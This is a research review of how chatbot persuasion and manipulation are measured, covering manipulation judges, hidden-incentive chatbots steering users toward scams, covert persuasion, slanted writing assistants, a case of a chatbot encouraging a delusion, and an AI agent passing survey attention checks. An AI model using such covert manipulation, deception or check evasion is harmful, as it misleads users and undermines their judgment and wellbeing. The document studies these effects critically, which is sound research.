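On a harder set of borderline cases, the judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its precision to 69.9%. The set contained only responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it provides little evidence about tactics the judge had missed. When experts reviewed a small sample, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and their agreement with lay readers was −0.046. Both figures are close to chance, so the result mainly shows how hard these cases are to label, though Akbulut and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that the judge had captured a more stable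 idea of manipulation.

The definition of an appeal to fear partly explains the difficulty, because it requires the speaker to exaggerate a real danger or invent one. A response that warns of innocent people going to jail because of facial recognition, as one of the static cards did, might meet the definition or might be a fair summary of documented cases. To tell the difference, a judge has to know the facts as well as recognise a frightening tone.

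In the simulated conversations, the judge flagged 64.5% of responses under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 1.9% when the model only had to help someone decide. The 1.9% suggests the judge seldom flags neutral text. But the steered rates are more than twice those with real participants, perhaps because simulated participants behave differently. The researchers could also give the model more adversarial instructions when no person would read the results. Simulations are an inexpensive way to look for tactics, but these figures are a poor guide to how often people will encounter them.

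### More tactics without clearly more influence

In the policy studies, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. This is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) does not consistently predict how often its influence succeeds (efficacy).

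For flips, the difference was about three points, and the data are compatible with explicit steering being anywhere from three points worse to nearly ten points better, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from the tactics.

Explicit steering also did reliably better on three measures outside the policy studies. It strengthened more beliefs in finance (49% compared with 42%) and health (59% compared with 50%), and it flipped more preferences in health (55% compared with 41%). The researchers counted tactics only in policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on those, so nobody knows whether Gemini used more tactics in the studies where explicit steering worked better. Explicit steering may also have done better because the chatbot could deceive people, for example by inventing benefits for a supplement, which non-explicit steering banned.

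Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning others and raising doubts about institutions were associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These correlations do not show which tactics work. Gemini may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning individual tactics while keeping the goal and the facts the same.

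### Chatbots with a hidden incentive

Unlike DeepMind's studies with people, an earlier experiment included a neutral chatbot. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions. About half chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Each decision had one option that suited the imaginary user and three harmful ones. The harmful products included a probable scam and a cheap device with a costly subscription, and the harmful ways of handling problems included self-blame.

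Participants rated all four options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The neutral version tried to help the user. The second had a hidden incentive that awarded 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the best. The third had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and guilt.

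| | Neutral | Hidden incentive | Incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: kept or moved to the best option | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Emotional problems: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: kept or moved to the best option | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

For the product decisions, the paper's abstract gives harmful shift rates of 62.3% with the hidden-incentive chatbot and 35.8% with the neutral one. The table uses figures from the paper's detailed results, which, unlike those in the abstract, add up to 100% with the other categories.

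The researchers counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift. This included someone who first preferred the subscription device and then preferred the scam, even though that person never gave up a good choice. The share of people who kept or moved to the best option is easier to interpret. For products, that share was about a third as high when the chatbot had a hidden incentive, so the effect does not depend on how the researchers counted switches between bad options.

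Each participant made three decisions, but the simplest statistical tests treated these as coming from different people, which overstates the precision of the results. A separate analysis that accounted for repeated decisions by the same person still found large differences between the neutral chatbot and each of the other two.

The list of tactics added almost nothing, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. But the version without the list was also told to consider the user's emotions and personality-related weaknesses before choosing a strategy, so it may have used flattery or false reassurance anyway. The researchers reported tactics only for the version with the list, so their experiment shows that the list was unnecessary but doesn't establish whether the harm depended on manipulative tactics.

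The stakes were also imaginary, so a participant who accepted bad advice about an unbranded fitness tracker lost nothing and had little reason to check the advice. DeepMind's participants thought they were spending part of a real bonus, but the study's policy questions had no correct answers, and changing someone's opinion about high-speed rail is not obviously harmful. An experiment could combine the strengths of both studies by using small real payments and options that are clearly worse for the participant, as long as the researchers repaid any losses.

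### Influence that is not manipulation

A change in behaviour, like a change in belief, does not by itself establish manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI's advantage over human persuaders extended to real donations in an experiment on charitable giving. The AI was instructed to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. If those facts were accurate and the AI was open about its purpose, it may have changed behaviour entirely through rational persuasion.

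Measuring both outcomes and tactics can help a developer detect failed attempts at manipulation, which may not show up in outcomes, and chatbots that mislead people by leaving things out, which a count of tactics could miss.

Both of DeepMind's steered conditions also hid Gemini's goal from participants. If concealing a goal is itself manipulative, the explicit and non-explicit steering conditions differ only in how much manipulation they involve. A useful addition would be a chatbot that announces which side it will argue for and then makes the same case. If it changed as many minds as the covert one, concealment would have added little to the effect, though hiding the goal might still be wrong.

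Google uses this kind of evidence when it decides whether a model needs extra safeguards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it did not reach the company's alert threshold. Comparing a new model with earlier ones helps developers judge what the release adds. But several increases could each be too small to be significant and still add up to a large one, so developers should also compare every new model with a fixed older model.

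## Experiments that test whether participants say what is expected

People who know they are in an experiment will do a surprising amount to oblige the experimenter. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes asking some acquaintances for a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment and were told to do the same typically asked "Where?" His team also gave volunteers some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each of which required 224 additions. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the volunteers did. Volunteers persisted for hours even when a card told them to tear up every sheet they finished. These trials were informal, with only three or four people in each group.

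Orne thought volunteers want the study to succeed, so they try to work out what it is meant to show and then help to show it. They can pick up cues from the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner or the procedure itself. Most chatbot persuasion studies give participants the same test before and after the treatment. Orne wrote that with this design, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

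Suppose a participant rates her belief in a conspiracy theory at 80 out of 100, reads a chatbot's case against it, and then rates her belief again. She may believe the theory as firmly as before but lower her rating to 60 because she thinks that is the response the study is looking for. Such deliberate compliance makes the study overstate how much beliefs changed.

She may instead really come to doubt the theory, partly because she expects an AI to know better than she does. In that case, talking to the chatbot did make her more sceptical, but it is less accurate to say that the model's arguments persuaded her. The effect might also be smaller among users who expect less of AI.

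Or she may see what the researchers want and resist it, marking 80 although her confidence has dropped to 70, which hides a real effect. Orne suspected that cues influence people most when they convey the experimenter's hopes without being obvious, because people who become fully aware of those hopes tend to "lean over backwards to be honest". He also thought that much of the response to cues is not conscious, so it is often hard to separate complying from really changing.

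Random assignment doesn't rule out this bias, because the treatment itself can suggest which answer is expected. In the conspiracy experiments, both groups rated their theory twice, but only one group heard a case against it before the second rating. A wish to please that affects both groups equally cancels out, but the measured effect still includes any difference in that wish between the groups, along with the real effect.

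### Signalling the wanted answer in both directions

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimate how large this bias could be by adding to it on purpose. They told some participants that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others to expect less. If these signals are stronger than the cues already in the experiment, the average answer that people would give with no wish to please lies somewhere between the two groups' averages.

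Seven online experiments with about 19,000 people used 11 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. Average behaviour differed between people given opposite signals about what the researchers expected, by 0.13 standard deviations on average and 0.29 at most. When the signals were blunter, telling people they would "do us a favor" by choosing more or less, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations.

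The method can also set lower and upper limits on a treatment's effect. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either unpaid or for one cent per 100 points. For the lower limit, de Quidt and colleagues compared paid people who got the "less" signal with unpaid people who got the "more" signal. For the upper limit, they swapped the signals. Pay raised effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the mild signals, and by between 0.23 and 1.21 with the blunt ones. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please cannot explain the whole effect.

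The same calculation would work for a chatbot that argues for a policy. The following average ratings are invented.

| Group | No signal | Told "more" | Told "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 62 | 64 | 59 |
| Unrelated chat | 50 | 51 | 49 |

The apparent effect is 62 − 50 = 12 points. The lower limit is 59 − 51 = 8 and the upper limit is 64 − 49 = 15, so at least eight points are real if the signals were strong enough. If asking for a favour instead produced averages of 70 and 48 after the persuasive chat and 57 and 44 after the unrelated one, the limits would be 48 − 57 = −9 and 70 − 44 = 26. This would show only that people can change their ratings a lot when asked, not that the effect is false.

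The limits also depend on most people not doing the opposite of what researchers ask. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having people do a task twice, the second time after bluntly telling them which way to change their behavior. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved the other way. Open resistance was rare, at least in games about small sums of money.

Such signals are harder to use in memory experiments because, as de Quidt and colleagues point out, a signal must change participants' wish to please without changing their honest answer. Telling viewers of a robbery video that the researchers expect more people to report a car also suggests that there was a car, which is itself misleading information. Researchers could instead say that they expect people to answer "yes" more or less often in general, but this signal may be weaker than the cue from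 a chatbot that has insisted there was a car.

### Whether the small effects are reassuring

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether telling participants the hypothesis changes the results. In five surveys with more than 12,000 participants, they repeated well-known political science experiments, such as one on whether people prefer a news story from an outlet that favours their party. Some participants got no information about the purpose, some got a hint and some read the full hypothesis. In one survey, some participants read one hypothesis and others read its opposite. The treatment effects were nearly the same whatever participants were told.

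Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people an extra $0.25 if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about five. It made no detectable difference among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. The researchers conclude that participants are mostly unable to produce the results researchers want, even when paid to do so.

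One reason they give is that a participant in a typical survey experiment sees only one version of the material and would have to guess what the other group saw. Guessing is much easier in a persuasion study, because someone who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot that favours nuclear power knows which way their rating is expected to move.

Another explanation is that many participants were not paying attention. A statistics blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays this objection from a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson's figures give it some support. In their first survey, explicitly stating the hypothesis raised the share of people who could later pick it from a list by only 14 to 19 percentage points. If each of those additional people had shifted their answers by ten points to help the researchers, and nobody else had,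 the average would have moved by less than two points. People who have to type replies to a chatbot probably notice more than people who take a survey.

Mummolo and Peterson also looked at participants who had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment without help. In the next experiment, the effect was six points larger among these participants, a difference that could be due to chance. If it was real and entirely due to a wish to please the researchers, it would have inflated the average effect from about 18 points to about 21. A three-point error would matter little for the conspiracy experiments, where belief fell by several times as much, but it would be as large as the reported advantage of a conversation with GPT-4o over a written message.

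More recent experiments had similar results. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested 2,254 people on the recruitment site Prolific. They used a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group, which is the closest of the three to a persuasion study. Learning the hypothesis changed what people thought the study was about but not how they behaved or judged.

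*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers openly gave participants cues about the expected result. Answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.46 away from it to 0.89 towards it. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the average shift is about five points, and the range runs from about 12 points away from the hypothesis to 22 towards it. The average doesn't justify subtracting five points from every chatbot study's result, because researchers added these cues deliberately and an ordinary study may contain weaker ones. But the range is so wide that a null result from one kind of experiment can't establish that another kind is unaffected.

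Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could change a study's result by pushing the two groups toward opposite answers. In a laboratory and on two online platforms, they never removed or reversed a real effect. In the larger online samples, though, they could create a statistically significant difference where there should have been none. Such pressure is therefore fairly unlikely to explain a chatbot effect of 12 points, but it is more of a concern for a difference of one or two points among tens of thousands of people.

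De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence from an economist's point of view and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. Pleasing the researcher usually costs participants money in an economic game, but not in an opinion rating. That difference may matter less than it seems, since people in the 2019 experiments responded to the signals about equally whether their choices were hypothetical or involved real money, though the sums were small.

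### Telling people that a sham system is AI

Expectation can also change what people do or feel when they have no obvious wish to please. Orne and a colleague had people in two groups each spend four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button, as in experiments on sensory deprivation. The experimenters gave the other group no button and told them they were only the controls. Neither group underwent sensory deprivation, but they differed on 13 of 14 measures in the direction expected from it.

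In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told people that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to help them. No such system existed, and the puzzles were equally difficult whether or not people were told it was on. In the first experiment, with 369 people, the description raised expectations. In the second, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed AI, and they rated their own performance higher with it. Neither experiment found a reliable difference in errors. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this may be because people who are good at puzzles expect to do better.

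The effect may extend to performance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, had 64 people identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace to their stress. Half read that the system had improved people's performance, and the others read that it had worsened performance, raised stress and was unreliable. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and did somewhat better on average when they believed it was on. A second study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

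Participants in the letter task knew when the AI was supposedly off, so they may have tried less hard then. In Kloft and colleagues' statistical model, the advantage when the AI was supposedly on comes from people taking in information faster, which extra effort might also produce. The experiment therefore can't show whether people did better because they believed they had AI help or worse because they believed they didn't.

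Both studies concern people's own performance, which is different from trusting what an AI says about a crime or a policy. But they suggest that telling participants a chatbot is experimental or unreliable may not remove their faith in it. Researchers could measure how much that faith affects what people believe by giving everyone the same text and telling only half of them that an AI wrote it for them personally, so that any difference in belief would come from the label.

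### Cues in chatbot experiments

Whether compliance is an error depends on whom the person is trying to please. A real witness may agree with a police interviewer out of deference, and researchers studying police chatbots should count that agreement. De Quidt and colleagues note that an employee's response to a bonus may likewise include a response to what the boss seems to want. But a volunteer who agrees because she thinks psychologists are hoping for false memories is responding to the study, so her answer is little evidence of how witnesses behave. When a chatbot introduced as police asks the questions and the researchers' test follows in the same session, researchers can't tell from a volunteer's answers whether she was trying to please the police or them.

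A chatbot that corrects users gives them an especially strong cue because it tells them which answer is supposed to be right. The same misleading question on a printed form only implies that there was a car. The difference between their effects therefore includes any extra compliance that the corrections produce. Corrections may also provoke resistance in people who are sure of what they saw, which would partly hide the effect on everyone else.

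In persuasion studies, the most obvious hint about the expected answer is being asked for a second rating straight after the argument. Researchers often defend this design by citing a 2021 paper by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found that asking the same question twice does not distort treatment effects. The critique *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this finding rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Researchers running a chatbot study could check this by leaving out the first rating for a random half of participants. If the effect is the same size in both halves, repeating the question is not producing it, though the argument itself may still hint at the expected answer.

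Studies in which the model argues for a claim with some people and against it with others need particular care, because participants who say what is expected will shift their answers in opposite directions in the two groups. If everyone shifts their answer by three points to be helpful, the gap between the groups grows by six.

Researchers have traditionally used cover stories to hide what a study is testing. Mummolo and Peterson describe a study of racial attitudes whose participants were told it was about "people and places in the news". Orne was sceptical of this approach because students knew so much about such deception that they distrusted honest experimenters too. One told him, "Psychologists always lie!" Participants who are given a cover story may also form some other guess about the study's purpose without the researcher knowing. Cover stories are more useful in memory experiments,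 where the test can be a surprise, than in persuasion studies, where participants can tell which side the chatbot is on after a message or two.

### What each check can detect

The simplest check is to ask participants what they think the study was testing. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide what they have guessed to avoid spoiling their results, and experimenters prefer not to find out. He advised starting with an open question, not accepting "I don't know" as an answer, and using an interviewer who has not seen how the participant behaved.

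Even an honest answer shows only that a person knew the purpose, which she may have worked out afterwards by noticing that her rating had moved. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by using people's guesses about a previous experiment. The question may not help much in a persuasion study, because if nearly everyone can name the aim, there are too few unaware participants for a comparison. Asking people directly whether they went along with the researchers, as the Irish team did after the lost-in-the-mall interviews, detects only compliance that people recognise and will admit.

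Separating the outcome survey from the conversation is a better test of compliance. The typing experiment on false confessions did this by having a stranger question the students outside the room. Researchers studying chatbots could invite participants a few days later to what looks like an unrelated opinion poll that includes the key statement among many others. A random half should instead get the same questions at the same time in a survey that is openly part of the study. If the open survey shows a larger effect, the difference is probably compliance, and if it shows a smaller one, people were resisting the answer they thought was expected. Forgetting can't explain either difference, because both halves waited equally long. The comparison will not detect real changes that came from faith in AI, since those should appear in both surveys.

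A delayed test without this separation is weaker, because someone who marked 60 to be helpful may mark 60 again to look consistent. Mummolo and Peterson mention a study that asked its key question only in the final survey, so that participants would not feel pressure to keep their opinions stable. Momentary politeness probably does not explain all of the conspiracy study's lasting effect, but participants had already given the researchers a lower rating and may have stayed close to it to look consistent.

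Paying for accuracy works only when there is a correct answer. Mummolo and Peterson cite research in which small bonuses halved the gap between rival partisans' answers to factual questions, so some of that gap probably didn't reflect sincere beliefs. In a robbery experiment, a bonus for each correct answer would give viewers who say "yes" to be agreeable a reason to stop doing so. But viewers who trust the chatbot's supposed records would have a reason to follow them more closely, so false answers given despite the bonus are good evidence of false belief but not of false memory.

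In Orne's most unusual check, people who never take part in the experiment hear the procedure, look at the materials and fill in the final test as they think they would have done after the treatment. If their answers reproduce the result, the cues alone could have produced it. For a chatbot study, these people should learn which side the chatbot takes but not read its arguments, because the arguments might persuade them. Orne called the method an approximation. A match is ambiguous because people may predict an effect correctly from knowing how others react to good arguments.

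A mismatch between what readers of the procedure predict and what participants do is more informative than a match. Readers might well predict that people will move towards the chatbot's side, but they would find it harder to predict which of two chatbots arguing the same side will move people further. Participants, who meet only one of the chatbots, have no better way of knowing. Compliance is therefore a less likely explanation for differences between models or instructions than for the overall effect of a conversation, unless one version makes its aim much more obvious than the other.

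## Users' own reports of being influenced

Researchers can also ask people directly how a chatbot affected them. Their answers are more trustworthy about their present state of mind than about what caused it. Someone who says "I remember the car" may be lying or using "remember" loosely, but nobody else is better placed to know whether she seems to remember a car. If she says "the chatbot changed my mind," she is making a claim about a cause. To be sure of it, she would have to know what she thought before the conversation, what she thinks now, and what she would think now if it had never happened. She may misremember her earlier view, and she cannot observe what she would think without the conversation.

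Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. In one study, shoppers chose the best pair of stockings from a row of four identical pairs. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked to explain a response, they judge what would plausibly have caused it. If so, a user who thinks chatbots are unreliable may deny that one influenced her, whether or not it did, because such influence seems unlikely to her.

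People also leave out influences they must have known about. In an experiment in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, most participants first misjudged which of two lines was longer, then accepted the correct answer from someone presented as an expert. When they gave arguments for their new answer, many did not mention the expert. About 24% of participants in the US and 11% in Japan cited how the lines looked, although they had earlier looked at the same lines and reached the opposite conclusion. They may have been giving the best argument for the answer rather than explaining how they had changed their minds, and people can misread a survey question about influence in the same way.

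### Remembering an earlier opinion

In 1970 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell reported that people whose opinions had shifted tended to remember having always held the new opinion. They recorded students' opinions and a week later had some of the students write essays against their own side, which tends to move people towards what they have written. The opinions these students remembered holding before the essay closely matched their opinions after it. Critics replied that students may have given matching answers because of the order of the questions.

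Goethals and Reckman (1973) found a similar effect after a conversation. As *Our Secret Attitude Changes* recounts, they asked high school students about several social issues, including bussing children to school to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, students who agreed with one another about bussing met to discuss it. Each group also included a well-prepared student who was secretly working with the researchers and argued for the other side. The students' opinions moved towards his, and they then recalled their original opinions as much closer to the new ones than they had been, even though they knew that the researchers had their original answers and would check.

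Suppose a user's support for a policy is 30 out of 100, a chatbot raises it to 50, and she then recalls it as having been 46. Researchers who survey her only afterwards and subtract her recalled rating from her current one will find a change of four points instead of 20. If they ask whether the chatbot changed her mind, she will probably say no.

Researchers running a randomised experiment don't need to ask about opinions beforehand, because they can compare the groups' opinions afterwards without relying on anyone's memory. Problems arise when participants have to judge how much their own opinions have changed.

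Reported and measured changes can differ widely even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people rated the same moral scenarios in several sessions, and 16.2% said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind about at least one. People who reported a change and whose ratings had changed accounted for only 16% to 19% of all measured changes. Some others reported a change but gave the same ratings as before. Ratings also vary through inattention and chance, so not every unreported change was a change of mind that someone had missed.

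### Writing assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from a language model set up to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose model favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

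The researchers asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, because asking beforehand might have made them feel committed to the views they stated. The assistant shifted participants' present opinions by about 20% of a standard deviation and their recollections of their earlier opinions by 14%. If both figures compare assisted writers with people who wrote alone, subtracting recalled opinions from present ones would have recovered only about a third of the effect.

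Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Of those whose opinion it supported, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose opinion it opposed. The researchers had to group people by the opinions they recalled holding, so the assistant may have persuaded some of the people counted as already agreeing with it. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, 34% of those it agreed with said yes, compared with about 20% of those it opposed.

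Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of both the model's opinion and its influence. The evidence is stronger that they were unaware of its opinion. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, so most people who called the suggestions balanced were wrong. But a rise from 35% to 45% could come from only one person in ten changing their answer, in which case most people who denied any influence on their opinion would have been right.

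The question also asks about two things at once, so someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no clear way to answer. The comparison group had no assistant, so there is no baseline for how many people would call a neutral assistant unbalanced.

Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in 2026. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) reports that 2,582 people wrote short essays on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Some got autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that side on a five-point scale. People who instead read the AI's arguments as a list before writing shifted less. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded everyone's opinion weeks earlier,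 so they did not have to rely on participants' recall.

Roughly three quarters of the assisted writers called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and Dolan reports that most denied any influence on their thinking or arguments. In the first experiment, opinions also shifted among the assisted writers who accepted no suggestions, about 30% of the group. These writers chose not to accept suggestions, so they are not strictly comparable with the control group. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so this selection would more likely hide a shift than create one.

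In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. People can therefore know that an assistant is slanted and still move towards its side, so asking whether they noticed the slant doesn't reveal whether it influenced them.

Users can also notice an attempt to persuade them that hardly changes their views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Over eight weeks of this, opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants after a single openly persuasive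 conversation.

Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot nevertheless rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them than users of the unmodified chatbot did, and 0.12 higher on bias. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A general belief that chatbots are biased cannot explain the difference, because both groups answered the same questions. The difference is small, about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so one user's rating would be little help in identifying which chatbot she had. It may also understate what users noticed when the subject came up, since it never did for 40% of the persuasion group. However, participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which ordinary users would have less reason to expect.

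People sometimes feel more influenced when they actually are. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalised advice from an AI moved people's rankings closer to the AI's, and people whose advice was tailored to their context also reported feeling more influenced.

*First Impressions* (2026) compares reported and measured influence more directly. Participants rated four products after reading an AI summary and again after reading customer reviews, in random order, and then ranked their sources by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28%. (Other percentages in the paper imply nearly 40%, unless they describe a different set of cases.) The paper treats the gap as influence that people failed to recognise, but a source can help without changing a rating. For example, reviews that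 confirm a good first impression may convince someone to buy, even though this measure would show no influence.

### Whose idea it was

A user who puts a chatbot's argument into her own words may later believe she thought of it herself. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Tim Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember what a chatbot contributed.

Researchers gave each of 184 people eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas per problem, each written as one to three keywords. Participants worked alone on half the problems and had to take their ideas for the rest from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, where they could only copy its text and delete words. Participants then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and copying from the chatbot.

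About a week later, they saw the 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether the idea and the sentence had been their own work or made with AI, and how confident they were. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would involve remembering their earlier work. The statistical model used in the study gives these rates of correct answers:

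| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Own | 38% | 79% |
| Own | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When people had written their own sentence about an AI's idea, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time. When the AI had written the sentence about a person's idea, they credited the AI with the idea 36% of the time. A survey about AI's influence could therefore miss some influence and record some that never occurred.

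People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. For AI ideas that they had written up themselves, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average but got fewer than four in ten answers right. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The low scores in the two mixed rows may partly reflect how people guessed. The test showed them the sentence but not the original keywords. Someone who had forgotten where the idea came from could sensibly assume it had the same source as the sentence, which is right in the first and last rows but wrong in the middle two. Mixing human and AI work may therefore harm memory less than the table suggests. A test that showed only the keywords would help check this.

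People also said they remembered working on 39% of the unseen sentences about problems they had tackled, and 18% of those about problems new to them. These memories were false, though people may have been honestly reporting how the sentences felt to them.

The experiment had no group that worked with a human partner. *The AI Memory Gap* cites earlier research in which people who brainstormed together unknowingly claimed each other's ideas, so AI may be no worse than a colleague in this respect. Unlike a colleague, a chatbot usually keeps a record of the conversation, but participants in this experiment could not consult one.

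### Reports of chatbot-related delusions

Psychiatrists and journalists have described people who developed delusions while using chatbots heavily. *"You're Not Crazy"*, a 2025 case report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and assured her she was not crazy. She had also lost sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The delusions cleared up after treatment in hospital but returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulants while continuing to use chatbots.

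A report like this shows that a case occurred and what it looked like. Because the doctors had the logs, they did not have to rely on the patient's memory of what the chatbot wrote. They still could not know whether she would have stayed well without the chatbot. Lack of sleep and stimulants were also plausible causes, and her medication had changed before the relapse.

Published cases can't show how often chatbots cause psychosis, because doctors write up unusual patients and journalists hear from families who already suspect the chatbot. Some users will also develop psychosis for unrelated reasons. If 25 in every 100,000 adults did so each year, 25,000 of a chatbot's 100 million adult users would too.

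A survey of randomly chosen users would at least have a known denominator, but surveys are bad at counting rare experiences. Suppose one user in 1,000 has had a delusion that a chatbot encouraged, and 1% of the others answer "yes" by mistake, as a joke or because they understood the question differently. Among 10,000 respondents, about ten would have had such a delusion, and about 100 others would wrongly answer yes. Some of the ten would probably answer no, because people who still have a delusion believe it. Clinical interviews with everyone who answered yes would remove many of the false cases, but finding the people who wrongly answered no would require interviewing some of the others too, or using another source, such as conversations classified for signs of delusion.

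People can misjudge causes, including whether a chatbot caused their delusion. A recovered patient may blame the chatbot for beliefs that began before she used it, and her relatives may do the same because they first learned of the beliefs from her conversations with it. To investigate causes, researchers would need to establish when symptoms started and compare the earlier chatbot use of people who became ill with that of similar people who did not.

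### When researchers overrule participants

Researchers who doubt self-reports can also make the opposite mistake and assume they know better than the participants. In the Irish lost-in-the-mall experiment, judges found false memories in 35% of people, although only 14% said they remembered the event. During the controversy of the 1990s, some therapists treated a client's lack of any memory of abuse as a possible sign that she had repressed it. By that reasoning, the client's answer couldn't count as evidence against abuse, whether or not she remembered any.

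In studies of AI influence, researchers may count a user as influenced if she says the chatbot changed her mind, and as unknowingly influenced if she says it didn't. But an average shift in opinion shows only that the chatbot changed some people's opinions, and she may not be one of them.

A fairer test for unrecognised influence is to record people's opinions beforehand and then check whether those who deny being influenced still moved further towards the chatbot's side than a comparison group did. The people who deny being influenced will probably include many whom the chatbot did not move, so a clear shift among them would be good evidence that some were mistaken. Williams-Ceci and colleagues collected the kind of data this test needs in their second experiment.

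If someone denies having a memory, researchers should normally accept her denial. They may have a specific reason to doubt her, for example if she described the event as remembered and denied it only after learning that it was invented. In that case they should state the reason and publish the count both with and without the people they overruled.

### Answers written by AI

All of these methods rely on participants writing their own answers. In research published in 2025, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people on Prolific, and about a third said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Because that figure is self-reported, it may be too low. The same year, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed whole surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

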